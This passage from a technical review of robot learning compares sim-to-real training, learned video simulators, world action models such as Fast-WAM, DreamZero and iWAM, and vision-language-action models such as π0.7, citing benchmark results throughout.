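Swift's policy is a small network without memory, so unlike the walking robot it could not adapt to new physics in flight. Its weights already encoded how this drone flew on this track. Kaufmann and colleagues also tested planning methods, including model predictive control. These matched or beat Swift when the physics was simplified and the drone's position was known perfectly. Their performance collapsed when those conditions did not hold, and none had competitive lap times even with motion capture. For a fast task with a known track, this is strong evidence against planning at run time, at least with hand-written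 models. However, Swift was narrowly specialized. It could not recover from a crash, and a change in lighting could make its vision system fail.

In April 2025 a team from Delft University of Technology raced without some of the special conditions, in an Abu Dhabi competition whose organisers ruled out motion capture and precise measurement of the track. Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) report in *MonoRace* that their drone beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament, flying at up to 100 km/h. A network with three layers of 64 units sent commands straight to the motors 500 times a second.

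The training varied most of the drone's physical parameters by 40–50%. Forces measured in the fastest flight sometimes differed from the simulator's standard model by more than 30%, but the drone stayed stable. Bahnam and colleagues take this as a sign that heavy randomisation prepares a policy for effects nobody modelled. They may be right, but the network used on that flight had trained with at least 45% variation in most parameters, so its training may have already included similar forces.

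The MonoRace drone does use a predictive model during the race. It works out its position by combining what its camera sees of the gates with a mathematical model of how it moves. The network, however, chooses motor commands without comparing imagined futures. Many robots described as model-free probably rely on a similar predictor to help estimate their state.

Walking robots have used the same combination of wide randomisation, memory and corrections from real trials. He and Xu describe a two-legged robot, Digit, that walked outdoors in 2024 with a policy trained only in simulation, adapting through its record of recent observations and actions. A 2025 system called ASAP learned a correction from real trials of a humanoid, the Unitree G1, and used it to retrain agile whole-body movements. Another 2025 project trained one walking policy on about a thousand simulated bodies and ran it on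 two physical robots that were not among them. These demonstrations are impressive, but the evidence for such claims is weaker than the videos make it look. He and Xu graded 185 papers on transfer in robot learning, not all about simulators. Only 15 both isolated what was being transferred and reported how much their results varied, and none had an independent replication.

### Simulators learned from video

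Writing a simulator by hand is laborious. OpenAI's simulated Rubik's cube had 26 pieces with 66 ways to move, and it turned properly only after engineers bevelled the edges by 1.4 mm. Doing such work for everything in a kitchen would be impractical. A video model trained on recordings could in principle simulate the kitchen without anyone describing it, and researchers use such models for training, for testing and as environments for agents to act in.

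A video model can generate training data before anyone knows the actions. According to He and Xu, DreamGen (2025) generates clips of a task and then uses another network, such as an inverse dynamics model, to infer the actions that would have produced them. A policy then trains on the clips as if they were demonstrations, so it inherits their errors. If a clip shows a box stopping 0.3 m after a hard shove on a waxed floor, when a real box would slide farther, the policy learns to shove too hard. He and Xu add that judging the value of such data requires a comparison in which both sides start from the same number of real demonstrations.

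To test a policy, a video model must respond to the policy's actions. The policy receives an image and chooses an action, the video model generates the next image given that action, and the cycle repeats until the task succeeds or fails. In 2025 Google DeepMind tested its Gemini Robotics policies this way, in a simulator built on its video generator Veo. The company's Genie 3 generates whole environments the same way, frame by frame as an agent moves through them.

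A simulated test is useful only if policies that do well in it also do well on the robot. OpenAI's block results show that this can fail even with a hand-written simulator. Across the six policies in the table, the simulated and real averages have a correlation of about 0.67, and the five automatic stages come in the same order in both. But the policy with hand-chosen ranges ranked third in simulation and second worst on the hand. The simulated test used nearly the same ranges this policy had trained on, so it measured how well the policy had learned those conditions. MonoRace's simulator predicted average lap times closely, but not crashes. The fastest network completed 94 of 100 simulated runs but only one of four real ones, partly because the simulator did not reproduce errors in the drone's vision. A developer could use that simulator to choose the fastest network, but not the one least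 likely to crash.

Another risk with learned simulators is that people will judge them by how good they look. Hou and colleagues warn that plausible video is not enough. A model that drew a box perfectly but always showed it stopping at 0.3 m would beat a blurrier, more accurate model on picture quality, but a policy trained in the sharper model would learn that every shove works.

The vision results from these projects support the same conclusion. OpenAI trained a network on simulated images to judge the orientation of a Rubik's cube. Without randomised appearance, its error was 4° on simulated images and 129° on real ones. Randomising colours and lighting raised the simulated error to about 7° but cut the real error to about 8°. Realistic images also help a policy to recognise what it sees. In SplatSim, which rebuilds real scenes from photographs, policies trained in simulation succeeded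 in 86% of real trials, compared with 97.5% for policies trained on real data. But He and Xu note that better images do not correct a wrong model of contact.

### Where the method fails

Contact is the most persistent difficulty for simulators. When a finger presses on a cup, both surfaces deform, friction changes with speed, and the contact alternates between sticking and slipping. Aljalbout and colleagues explain that simulators replace this with a few points of contact and simplified friction to keep the computation fast, which can produce grasps that would not hold in reality. Simulators also rarely model how motors weaken as the battery drains or how joints loosen with wear.

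Soft objects are harder, because their shape can change in many ways and a robot can't see how stiff they are. He and Xu describe a 2018 policy for handling cloth, trained in simulation with randomised images and physics. On a real arm it succeeded about 90% of the time at its easiest task, but only about 40% at folding diagonally and 47% at hanging. They conclude that heavier randomisation has helped least with cloth. Changing what the robot carries over from simulation has helped more. For example, a robot can learn to fling a cloth open in simulation and then adjust the movement in the real world.

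Randomisation also cannot supply physics that the simulator lacks. The survey *World Models* (2026) points out that randomisation varies the parameters of a fixed physics engine, whose assumptions about contact may be wrong at any setting. OpenAI's robot hand could turn a sphere only a few times. Andrychowicz and colleagues suspect either that they had not randomised anything related to rolling, or that a ball's motion is more sensitive to small flaws in the hand, such as screw holes.

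The robot pushing the box can fail in the same way. Suppose a thick film of oil covers the floor, so that the drag on the box is proportional to its speed. The sliding distance is then proportional to speed instead of speed squared. A nudge at 0.5 m/s might still move the box 0.127 m, as on the waxed floor. The robot would apply the square-root rule and shove at 0.77 m/s, and the box would stop after about 0.2 m, because reaching the target now takes 1.18 m/s. Training on ten thousand dry floors would not help, because on all of them distance grows with the square of speed. A robot that had also trained on oily floors could learn to tell the two kinds apart by nudging the box twice at different speeds, but its builders would first have to think of simulating oil or collect data from an oily floor.

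## Robots that learn to predict video and actions together

World action models (WAMs) start from video generators that companies have trained on enormous amounts of recorded footage. This footage shows oil spilling, piles collapsing and cloth crumpling, without anyone having to program them into a simulator. In 2026 several groups compared closely matched WAMs with and without video prediction during training, and with and without predicting the future before each movement. These experiments are the most direct test of what prediction contributes in training and at run time.

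### The parts of a world action model

*Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical design. It combines Wan2.2, an open video generator with 5 billion parameters, with an action network of 1 billion parameters. One encoder compresses the camera images into latent states, and another processes the typed instruction. At every layer, the action network can draw on the generator's internal states through attention, the operation that lets one element of a transformer network take in information from others. A mask sets which elements may draw on which. Given a camera image and an instruction, the model can produce a chunk of 32 actions and nine video frames that cover the same period.

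Training minimises two errors at once:

L = L_act + λL_vid

L_act is the error in the predicted actions, L_vid is the error in the predicted video, and λ sets the weight of the video error. With λ = 0, the model is an ordinary policy initialized from a video generator. Computing L_vid doesn't require recorded actions, so footage of a person doing a task can improve the generator even though it contains no motor commands.

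A trained WAM can use its generator in several ways:

- It can generate the future video first and then use inverse dynamics to infer which actions would lead to it.
- It can generate video and actions together, so that each influences the other as they take shape.
- It can skip the future. The generator processes the current image once, the action network works from the resulting internal states, and video prediction plays a part only in training.

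### Denoising and its cost

Video generators turn random noise into a clip step by step, a process called denoising. During training, the program mixes a real clip y with random noise ε to get (1 − t)y + tε, where the noise level t runs from 0 (a clean clip) to 1 (pure noise). The network learns to estimate ε − y, the direction from the clip to the noise. At run time, it starts from pure noise, estimates this direction, takes a small step the opposite way, and repeats. The action network generates actions the same way.

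A single number can represent the clip. Suppose every recorded demonstration of "slide the box away" moves the box 0.3 m. If the random starting number is 1.2, the direction is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, and subtracting 0.09 ten times gives 0.3.

Now suppose the demonstrators slid the box 0.3 m half the time and 0.9 m the other half. Pure noise carries no information about the distance, so the network's best first step aims at the average, 0.6 m, for every starting number. No demonstrator slid the box that distance. As the noise decreases, the estimates shift towards 0.3 m or 0.9 m. With small enough steps, starting numbers above zero end at 0.9 m and those below zero end at 0.3 m.

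Each denoising step requires a full pass through the generator, and a video contains far more data than a list of actions. Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026) timed a model much like Fast-WAM on one graphics card in *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* With ten denoising steps, the model took 287 ms per chunk when it generated the video alongside the actions and 62 ms when it generated only the actions. Their timings imply that one pass over the future frames takes about 24 ms, and one step of the small action network about 5 ms. Most of the delay therefore comes from denoising the future video, although the robot executes only the actions.

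### DreamZero on unfamiliar tasks

*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents DreamZero, an Nvidia system in which a single network with 14 billion parameters denoises video and actions together. A simple version took 5.7 seconds to compute 1.6 seconds of movement. Generating only the actions would have saved little time, because every action step also ran the full network.

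Ye and colleagues let the robot carry out one chunk while the computer worked on the next, split the work between two graphics processors, and reused results that barely changed between steps. In a final stage of training, they trained the network to output finished actions while its video was still mostly noise, so one denoising step was enough. The time per chunk fell to 150 ms, which allows about seven updates a second. After each chunk, real camera images replace the predicted frames in the network's memory, so errors in the video do not build up across chunks.

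The team trained DreamZero on about 500 hours of varied recordings from a two-armed robot, then tested it in new rooms with new objects on ten tasks missing from that data, such as ironing and untying shoelaces. Over 80 trials scored with partial credit, DreamZero averaged 39.5%, and the best VLA averaged 16.3%. DreamZero scored 85.7% at taking a hat off a mannequin. In a second experiment, with a one-armed robot and 20 tasks involving unfamiliar verbs, it fully completed only 9 of 40 trials, still more than the two VLAs, which completed 5 and 3.

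DreamZero could also learn from video without action records. Adding 10 to 20 minutes of footage of people or another robot doing unfamiliar tasks raised its score on those tasks by more than 42% in relative terms.

Ye and colleagues traced most failures to the generated video, because the robot usually did what the video showed even when the video was wrong. They conclude that better video generators would directly make better robots. But one network produces the video and the actions from the same internal states, so the two could match even if the actions did not depend on the video. The comparison with VLAs also changes the pretraining data, network size and training objective, so it cannot isolate the effect of predicting the future while the robot moves.

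### Fast-WAM: video in training only

Yuan and colleagues designed Fast-WAM to isolate that effect. During training, the mask lets the action network use the current image but not the future frames, so they can leave out the future frames at run time. They also built one version that generates video and actions together, another that generates the video first, and a version of Fast-WAM trained without the video error.

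Yuan and colleagues tested these models in two simulated benchmarks. LIBERO has four sets of ten tasks for one robot arm, with 500 demonstrations per set. Three sets vary spatial relations, objects and goals respectively, and the fourth, LIBERO-Long, contains longer tasks. RoboTwin 2.0 has more than 50 tasks that require two arms, such as handing over a block or stacking bowls. For RoboTwin, they trained on 2,500 demonstrations in tidy scenes and 25,000 in heavily randomised ones, and tested in both kinds of scene. In both benchmarks the test tasks also appear in training, so these tests are in distribution. The table gives average success rates in per cent.

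| Version | RoboTwin | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM, no future at run time | 91.8 | 97.6 |
| Video and actions together | 90.6 | 98.5 |
| Video first, then actions | 91.3 | 98.0 |
| Fast-WAM trained without the video error | 83.8 | 93.5 |

Training on video halved the failure rate on RoboTwin, and generating future video at run time gave no further improvement on average. Results varied widely between tasks, though. In randomised scenes, generating video and actions together cut success at pressing a stapler from 97% to 50% but raised success at moving a stapler onto a pad from 64% to 81%. On a physical robot folding towels, the version without video training succeeded 10% of the time, far below the other three versions. Fast-WAM took 190 ms to choose its actions, and the video-first version took 810 ms.

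Yuan and colleagues conclude that video prediction may help mainly through what the network learns from it during training. Their experiment supports this for familiar tasks. It doesn't measure the value of web video, because even the version trained without the video error started from the pretrained generator. The size of the training benefit is also uncertain. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later trained the same kind of model without the video error in *Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable* and got 81.9% on LIBERO, almost 12 points below Yuan and colleagues' figure.

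### Changed scenes and tasks learned from video

Neither benchmark tests the unfamiliar situations at the centre of the dispute. Zhou and colleagues compared two versions of Fast-WAM, one that generates the future along with its actions and one that skips it. The versions had the same architecture and training settings and differed only in the mask. On the standard LIBERO tasks they scored nearly the same, 97.75% with future generation and 96.85% without it.

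They then ran the same trained models on LIBERO-Plus, which keeps the tasks but varies the camera position, lighting, background, sensor noise, object layout, wording of the instruction, and robot's starting pose. The version that generates the future succeeded 67.72% of the time, compared with 53.75% for the version that skips that step. When the researchers retrained both on 10 demonstrations per task instead of 40 to 50, they scored 96.95% and 88.50%, respectively, on standard LIBERO.

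The last test withheld one of the four LIBERO sets from training. With no data about the withheld tasks, both versions nearly always failed, with success rates of 6.25% and 2.10%. Zhou and colleagues then trained the video part on footage of those tasks, without action records. The success rate rose to 69.90% for the version that generates the future, but reached only 5.90% for the version that skips this step.

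This last gap is so large because only one of the two action networks can draw on the future frames. That network can treat a new task as matching a video, since it has already learned from other tasks which movements produce which changes. In the other version, the footage can affect the actions only by changing how the generator encodes the current image. The test is therefore hard for the second design almost by construction, but learning a task by watching is useful, and here it depended on using the generator's prediction at run time.

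The difference under changed surroundings is less certain. Wang and colleagues report 59.1% on LIBERO-Plus for a model that generates video and actions together and 51.5% for Fast-WAM, so their gap is about half the size. LIBERO-Plus also varies the camera images, instructions and starting positions, but none of its seven changes involves friction or weight. A high score therefore shows that a model tolerates unfamiliar scenes, but not that it can handle changes in either.

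### One pass over pure noise

Zhou and colleagues next tested how much of the future video the robot has to generate. In the version trained to generate it, they stopped updating the video after a chosen number of the ten denoising steps, while the action network ran all ten. On LIBERO's spatial tasks, one video step gave nearly all the benefit. It beat the version that skips generating the future by about 26 points under changed surroundings and by 90 points on new tasks learned from video. The other nine steps never added more than 1.8 points and sometimes lowered the score.

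In that single pass, the generator receives pure random noise in place of future frames. The researchers therefore built Simple-WAM, which runs the generator once on the current image and a block of noise, then passes the resulting internal states to the action network. During training, the future is pure noise in half of the examples and has varying amounts of noise in the rest. Simple-WAM takes 75 ms per chunk. The scores below are the average percentage of sub-goals completed on the physical robot and the percentage success rate in simulated tests.

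| Test | Generates the future | Skips the future | Simple-WAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus, changed surroundings | 67.7 | 53.8 | 79.5 |
| LIBERO, 10 demonstrations per task | 97.0 | 88.5 | 97.2 |
| New LIBERO tasks, video only | 69.9 | 5.9 | 73.6 |
| New RoboTwin tasks, video only | 47.3 | 4.8 | 44.5 |
| Physical robot, changed surroundings | 68.3 | 25.2 | 69.2 |
| Physical robot, new task, video only | 68.9 | 10.0 | 87.8 |

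If one pass over noise is enough, the robot may not be predicting anything. The noise contains no information about the future. It may only put the generator into the mode in which its internal states are most useful, since the generator was pretrained to turn noise into video. Zhou and colleagues found some support for this. When they replaced the noise with zeros or with placeholder values learned in training, success on LIBERO's spatial tasks under changed surroundings fell from 87.5% to 65.3% and 59.8%, respectively. They attribute the drop to inputs that were absent from the generator's pretraining. Simple-WAM also beat full generation on LIBERO-Plus by almost 12 points, so sharper prediction cannot explain its advantage there. They suggest that an unfamiliar image corrupts the video the model generates, whereas noise has no content to corrupt.

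The result on new tasks fits this explanation less well. Training the generator on footage of the new tasks raised Simple-WAM's success from 10.1% to 73.6%, while the version that skips the future gained almost nothing from the same footage. The states that the noise produced must therefore have carried information specific to the new tasks from the video part to the actions. The mathematics of denoising suggests that this information was a blurred forecast, made in a single pass. When the input is pure noise, the training error is smallest if the network estimates the average of all the futures that could follow from the image and instruction. In the example of the box, this average is the 0.6 m slide.

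Both explanations are probably right, for different tests. When the camera angle is unfamiliar, the action network mostly needs reliable features of the current scene. For a task it was trained on only through video, it needs a prediction of what should happen next, and a blurred one is enough if there is essentially one way to do the task.

### When the average future is not enough

In *iWAM*, Kapoor, Sobol Mark and colleagues (2026) found that blurred forecasts fail when a situation allows more than one sensible future, as many do. They trained WAMs on Droid, which contains about 95,000 recordings from 564 scenes and was also used for V-JEPA 2-AC. They tested the models on simulated and physical robots in scenes that Droid doesn't contain.

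Fast-WAM succeeded in 11 of 120 simulated trials (9.2%), while the version that generates the video first succeeded in 116 (96.7%). On the physical robot, they succeeded in 8 and 48 of 60 trials. These gaps are much larger than on LIBERO, probably because the data were more varied and the test scenes less familiar. Fast-WAM often handled objects that the instruction did not mention, or abandoned the right object after a missed grasp. In one task it moved at least one of three blocks into a bowl in 80% of trials but never moved all three. These failures to follow an instruction through to the end are weak evidence about whether the model understood how blocks move.

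Kapoor and colleagues then tried a shortcut close to Simple-WAM, in which the action network trains on the internal states from one pass over random noise. On LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that alters the objects, positions, wording and goals of LIBERO tasks, the shortcut did as well as generating the whole video. On the simulated Droid tasks, it succeeded less than 3% of the time. Simple-WAM also trains on partly noised versions of the real future, and nobody has tested it on Droid. But the shortcut's failure there suggests that Simple-WAM's success depended partly on tasks with little variety. By Kapoor and colleagues' measure, a video generated from random noise differed from the recorded one more than ten times as much on Droid as on LIBERO.

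They identify two causes. The first is that one pass aims at 0.6 m for every starting number, so the action network gets no information about which slide the box will make. The second is that running all the denoising steps during training can produce a video that doesn't match the recorded action. If the starting number led to 0.9 m but the recording showed a 0.3 m slide, the action network would receive a video of one slide and the shove for the other. In an experiment on Droid, training on fully generated videos produced almost as large an action error as training on a single pass.

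Their system, iWAM, avoids the mismatch by computing, for each recording, the noise from which the generator would have produced that particular future. A recorded slide of 0.9 m gets a starting number above zero, and the action network learns to pair that number with the harder shove. The team also trained the generator to go from noise to video in one large step, so that a single pass approximates the specific future and not the average. At run time, iWAM draws random noise, which selects one of the possible futures, and runs the generator once. It succeeded in 93.3% of simulated trials. A variant with a faster action network succeeded in 91.7% of simulated trials and 85% of trials on the physical robot, with about a sixth of the delay of generating the video first.

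iWAM never produces a picture of the future, but its internal states have to distinguish one possible future from another. That makes them more than generic visual features. The robot still doesn't compare several futures and choose the best, as the planners in an earlier section do. Kapoor and colleagues propose this as a next step, with each future scored after a single pass.

### Whether the actions depend on the forecast

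A probe can show that a network contains information about the future, but not that the network uses it, as with the probes of OpenAI's robot hand. Wang and colleagues tested whether Fast-WAM contains such information and whether the model uses it. They used a simple linear probe on the generator's internal states to predict how the scene would change. The deeper layers contained considerably more of this information than those of an otherwise identical model trained without the video error.

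The researchers then subtracted the part of the change that the robot's own pose and actions already explained, and removed the remaining predictive information from the states that the action network draws on. The actions changed less than they did when the researchers reran the model with different random noise. Video training had put predictive information into the network, but the action network made almost no use of it. This may explain why Fast-WAM matches the other WAMs on familiar tasks and falls behind elsewhere.

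In response, Wang and colleagues built RelayWAM, which adds a module with 35 million parameters, less than 1% of the system's total. The module collects information from the generator's deeper layers and passes it to the action network at every step as it denoises the actions. RelayWAM still generates no future frames. When the researchers repeated the erasure on RelayWAM, its actions changed markedly.

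To separate the two ingredients, they trained four models and tested them on LIBERO-Plus. The basic model scored 46.3%. Adding video training raised this to 51.5%, and adding the new module alone raised it to 56.4%. With both, the score was 72.0%, so video training was worth 5 points without the module and almost 16 with it. On a physical arm picking artificial apples under coloured lights, RelayWAM succeeded in 14 of 20 trials and Fast-WAM in 3. RelayWAM even scored slightly higher on LIBERO-Plus than a model that does generate the future, which reached 69.2%. (That model comes from *OpenWAM* (2026), which is a different project from the Stanford one of the same name described below.)

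The erasure test is better evidence than a success rate because it intervenes on the information itself. It also suggests that Zhou and colleagues went too far in concluding that future modelling is required at run time. At run time, RelayWAM's generator gets only the current image, with no block of noise and no future frames, but RelayWAM still gained 20 points over Fast-WAM. A WAM seems to need a route by which predictive information reaches the actions. Generating the future provides one, and so do Simple-WAM's pass over noise and RelayWAM's module. The group did not run the erasure test on Simple-WAM, which would have shown directly whether the actions depend on the blurred forecast or on better features of the present.

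### Adding prediction to a VLA

All these models start from a video generator, so their results might reflect some peculiarity of denoising. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?*, ran a similar comparison with VLAs. They took a network pretrained on images and text, and trained it to predict latent states of future camera images as well as actions. The prediction involves no denoising. They compared four ways of doing this:

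- The prediction serves only as an extra training signal, and the predictor disappears at run time.
- Extra elements in the network learn to summarise the future, and the action network draws on them.
- A parallel network predicts the future, and the action network draws on its internal states.
- A separate predictor hands its finished prediction to the action network.

The table below gives success rates in per cent. The first column is from LIBERO-Plus, and the second is from DOMINO, a benchmark in which the robot must handle moving objects. For the third, the team added prediction to π0.5, a VLA already trained on a large amount of robot data, and tested it on RoboTwin's tidy scenes.

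| Use of prediction | LIBERO-Plus | Moving objects | Pretrained π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8 | 10.6 | 69.1 |
| Training signal only | 74.1 | 11.9 | 63.6 |
| Extra elements | 72.9 | 13.5 | 68.7 |
| Parallel network | 76.2 | 15.5 | 71.3 |
| Separate predictor | 74.7 | 15.1 | 71.7 |

Keeping a predictor at run time helped more than using one only in training, but the difference on LIBERO-Plus was only one or two points, much less than Zhou and colleagues found for WAMs. The advantage was clearest with moving objects, where the world changes between a robot's observation and its action, but the best model still failed about 85% of the time.

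Adding prediction as a training signal made the pretrained π0.5 worse by more than five points. Ma and colleagues suggest that the prediction objective disturbed visual features that the robot's existing skills depended on. With the other VLA, which had less training on robot data, all four methods raised success on RoboTwin's long tasks from 30.7% to between 47% and 57%. So the training benefit that Yuan and colleagues found isn't guaranteed, and it may shrink or reverse when a model has already trained on a lot of robot data.

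### Predicting what an action will do

On familiar tasks, the order in which a model predicts video and actions hardly matters. In *OpenWAM*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built one model that can generate video first, actions first, both together, or each without using the other's predicted future. Averaged over LIBERO's four task sets, it scored 98.6% with video first, 98.0% with separate generation, 97.6% with both together and 96.8% with actions first. On three tasks with a physical two-armed robot, it scored 92.1% with video first and 91.9% with both together. These results agree with those of Yuan and colleagues.

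Giving the generator extra training first seemed to matter much more. Yu and colleagues spent 14 days on 32 graphics processors training Wan2.2 on about 14,600 hours of video of robots and people handling things. This raised the video-first model's success on LIBERO-Long from 68.4% to 97.8%. The same training also converted the generator to produce video strictly forwards in time, one chunk after another, so the experiment does not separate the effects of the two changes. Fast-WAM, which started from the generator without this training and does not generate chunk by chunk, scored 95.2% on the same tasks. Much of the 29-point gain may therefore come from adapting the generator to work chunk by chunk rather than from what it learned about robots.

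Yu and colleagues also studied the step from video to actions separately. They trained inverse dynamics models, which infer actions from video, then froze them and paired each with a video generator that had since learned four new tasks. An inverse model that received only the current state and the future video, and trained only on successful demonstrations, succeeded 21.5% of the time. Success rose to 84.0% when they added data made by returning the simulator to moments from the demonstrations and running other action sequences from there, most of which didn't have to accomplish anything. A model that also received the instruction and the history reached only 47.0% with the added data, perhaps because it had tied its actions to the old tasks. The video generators came from models trained on the new tasks with actions included, so the experiment doesn't test learning from video alone.

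The extra data had a similar effect on forward prediction, which is closest to a world model in the sense used here because it starts from the robot's actions, not from an instruction. Yu and colleagues trained a separate network to predict video from actions, gave it 16 different action sequences starting from the same state, and checked whether each predicted video was closer to its own true outcome than to the other 15. Guessing would be right 6% of the time. The network was right 21% of the time when trained only on demonstrations and 71% when trained on the varied actions.

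Successful demonstrations mostly show the results of good actions, so a network trained on them learns little about the results of bad ones. A robot trained only on boxes sliding to the mark has no examples of a shove that was too hard. Yu and colleagues could easily produce such examples because a simulator can return to exactly the same state 16 times. A physical robot can't do this, but they suggest that its failed and exploratory attempts could serve the same purpose.

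## Robots that learn from demonstrations, and how the two kinds compare

The experiments in the last section compared WAMs with altered versions of themselves. Robot builders usually face a cruder choice, between a WAM and a vision-language-action model (VLA), whose basic training doesn't include predicting the scene. By late 2026 many systems of both kinds had scores on the same benchmarks, but the scores are hard to interpret because two systems rarely differ only in whether they predict the scene.

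### How a VLA learns

A VLA starts as a vision-language model, a network that has learned from web data to produce text about images. Its builders then train it on demonstrations, usually recordings of people steering a robot by remote control. Each recorded moment pairs the camera image o and the instruction g with the action a that the person took next. Training adjusts the network so that its own action π(o, g) comes closer to the person's.

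Builders measure closeness in two main ways. Some treat an action as text. They might divide shove speeds from 0 to 5.12 m/s into 256 bins, give each bin a token, and train the network to assign a high probability to the right token, as a chatbot is trained to do with the next word. A shove at 1.33 m/s falls into the 67th bin. Others have the network generate actions by denoising, as WAMs do, but without generating video alongside them.

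Neither measure depends on what happened next. The recording includes the frames in which the box slid and stopped, but they serve only as inputs for later moments. Replacing them with frames of the box falling off the table would not change the network's error on the shove. The error also doesn't reflect how much a mistake matters. A shove that is 0.1 m/s too fast sends the box about 5 cm too far on the ordinary floor and about 8 cm too far on the waxed one, but the error in the action's numbers is the same.

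A VLA can still learn some physics from the people it copies. If they shove more gently on shiny floors, the VLA will learn to do the same. But suppose two floors look identical, and the demonstrators tell them apart by nudging the box first. A VLA that receives only the current image can't tell how far the nudge moved the box, so it can only guess between 1.33 and 0.77 m/s. If it also received the last few seconds of video, and the demonstrations covered enough floors, it could learn the square-root rule by copying alone.

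Demonstrations teach little beyond that because, as Yu and colleagues found, they rarely show what other actions would have done.

NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* bases its case for WAMs on this gap. A vision-language model learns to describe a mug, but not what happens to the mug when a gripper closes on it, so a VLA must learn all the dynamics from robot data. NVIDIA argues that a VLA often needs near-identical demonstrations of the same task, whereas a WAM can learn how objects move from any interaction, apply that knowledge in new scenes, and adapt to a new robot with fewer demonstrations. The article cites the slogan "VLAs are dead, long live World Action Models," which grew out of a talk by the NVIDIA researcher Jim Fan.

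### A VLA that attempts new tasks

Physical Intelligence's *π0.7*, announced in April 2026, is probably the best answer from the other side. It is a VLA, but its training data are far more mixed than NVIDIA's description suggests. They come from many kinds of robot, videos of people, and robots running earlier policies, including episodes that went badly.

Physical Intelligence reports that simply merging such data did not work well, because the same instruction was then paired with behaviour that varied in speed and skill. The company therefore labelled each episode with how the robot did the task, such as its speed and quality. The team can then train on clumsy episodes under a low-quality label and give the robot a high-quality label at run time.

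The company tested the model on kitchen appliances for which it had collected no demonstrations. When told to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, the robot made a few false starts and completed only part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps. After several rounds of this coaching, the team trained a second model to give the same step-by-step instructions. The robot could then do the task without a person's help, even though the team had still collected no remote-controlled demonstrations of it. The task was not wholly new to the model. The researchers searched the training data and found two episodes in which a different robot closed an air fryer, along with some related recordings from the public dataset Droid.

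In the second test, π0.7 folded laundry with two UR5e industrial arms. Its training data showed laundry folding only on a different, much smaller robot. The UR5e arms are heavy and have imprecise grippers, so the movements had to be quite different. π0.7 succeeded as often as expert operators who had produced the original folding data and were trying the task on the UR5e for the first time. Those operators averaged 375 hours of remote-control practice.

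This is closer to a change in physics than anything in the WAM benchmarks, since the same sleeve behaves differently when a heavier arm pulls on it. It still combines things the training data covered separately, which were other tasks on the UR5e and other robots folding shirts. But it is evidence against the claim that VLAs need near-identical demonstrations.

π0.7 also has an optional world model. In training, the network sometimes receives a picture of how the scene should look at the end of the current step. At run time, a lightweight image generator can supply that picture. With the generator switched on, π0.7 works as an inverse dynamics model and so follows the same recipe as a WAM that generates its video first, with a single still image in place of the video. The announcement does not compare performance with and without the generated pictures, so it is no evidence on how much the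 prediction helps. It does show that "VLA" and "WAM" have stopped being clean alternatives.

### Training from scratch

The robotics company Generalist says its model GEN-1 is neither a VLA nor a WAM. VLAs get most of their weights from language models and WAMs get most of theirs from video generators, but Generalist trained about 99% of GEN-1's parameters from scratch, using more than half a million hours of recorded physical interaction.

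Generalist argues that robot builders started from vision-language models because they had too little robot data. The company calls that pretraining a "crutch" and regards web video as another. In its view, once there is enough interaction data, a network designed for physical control from the start should do better than one adapted from something else. Generalist also objects to choosing between methods. It prefers to set a measurable goal, such as success rates above 99% on a new task after about an hour of robot data, and use any mixture of techniques that reaches it.

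The supply argument is plausible, and the same argument led language-model developers to prefer scale over hand-built structure. But Generalist's essay does not support it with a controlled comparison, and few other groups have enough data to run one. The essay is also not evidence against prediction. GEN-1 may well have learned to predict in training, since the company says it has spent over a year combining ideas from VLAs and world models.

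### Seven kinds of disturbance

In *Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?*, Huawei researchers Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) independently compared the two camps by testing finished models from both in altered scenes. They used LIBERO-Plus, the altered-scene benchmark from the last section, and built RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, an equivalent for two-armed robots with the same seven kinds of change.

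The table gives success rates in per cent on the two-armed benchmark. π0.5 and X-VLA are VLAs, and LingBot-VA is a WAM. MOTUS is a hybrid that trains alongside a video generator but produces its actions through a vision-language model.

| | π0.5 | X-VLA | MOTUS | LingBot-VA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered scenes | 78.4 | 65.6 | 87.0 | 92.1 |
| Camera | 45.6 | 23.2 | 21.6 | 28.9 |
| Starting pose | 27.6 | 65.2 | 85.0 | 36.2 |
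| Wording | 74.4 | 64.4 | 83.2 | 87.3 |
| Light | 49.6 | 63.1 | 84.6 | 89.0 |
| Background | 71.7 | 58.6 | 84.4 | 91.3 |
| Noise | 64.9 | 49.7 | 43.1 | 80.9 |
| Layout | 56.8 | 34.8 | 82.8 | 87.9 |
| All alterations | 58.6 | 53.1 | 71.5 | 74.2 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that WAMs are strongly robust to noise, lighting and layout. LingBot-VA scored 15.6 points higher than π0.5 in altered scenes, but it was already 13.7 points ahead in unaltered ones. LingBot-VA and X-VLA each kept 81% of their original success rate when scenes were altered, while MOTUS kept 82% and π0.5 kept 75%. By that measure, LingBot-VA, a WAM, was no more robust than X-VLA, one of the two VLAs.

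On LIBERO-Plus the order reversed, with π0.5 first at 85.7%, ahead of the WAMs Cosmos-Policy (82.2%) and GE-Act (80.3%). VLA-JEPA, a VLA that also learned to predict future latent states from videos of people, scored 77.9%. Zhang and colleagues attribute π0.5's result to its varied training on robot and web data, which it needed to make up for a backbone pretrained on still images, not video. After its video pretraining, Cosmos-Policy trained directly on 185 demonstrations of the test tasks. Needing so few demonstrations is an advantage for anyone who has little robot data, but LingBot-VA doesn't share it, having trained on about 16,000 hours of such data.

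The study also suggests why WAMs cope with some disturbances better than others. When the researchers added noise to the input image, Cosmos-Policy still generated future frames showing a clean, correctly moving arm. With some unusual backgrounds, the generated frames had warped shapes and wrong colours, which probably led to wrong actions.

Speed was the WAMs' clearest weakness. π0.5 took 63 ms to compute a chunk of actions. GE-Act, the fastest WAM, took 300 ms, or 4.8 times as long, and Cosmos-Policy took 390 ms. LingBot-VA took 5.2 seconds with the settings for RoboTwin, where it scored best.

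### The scores since then

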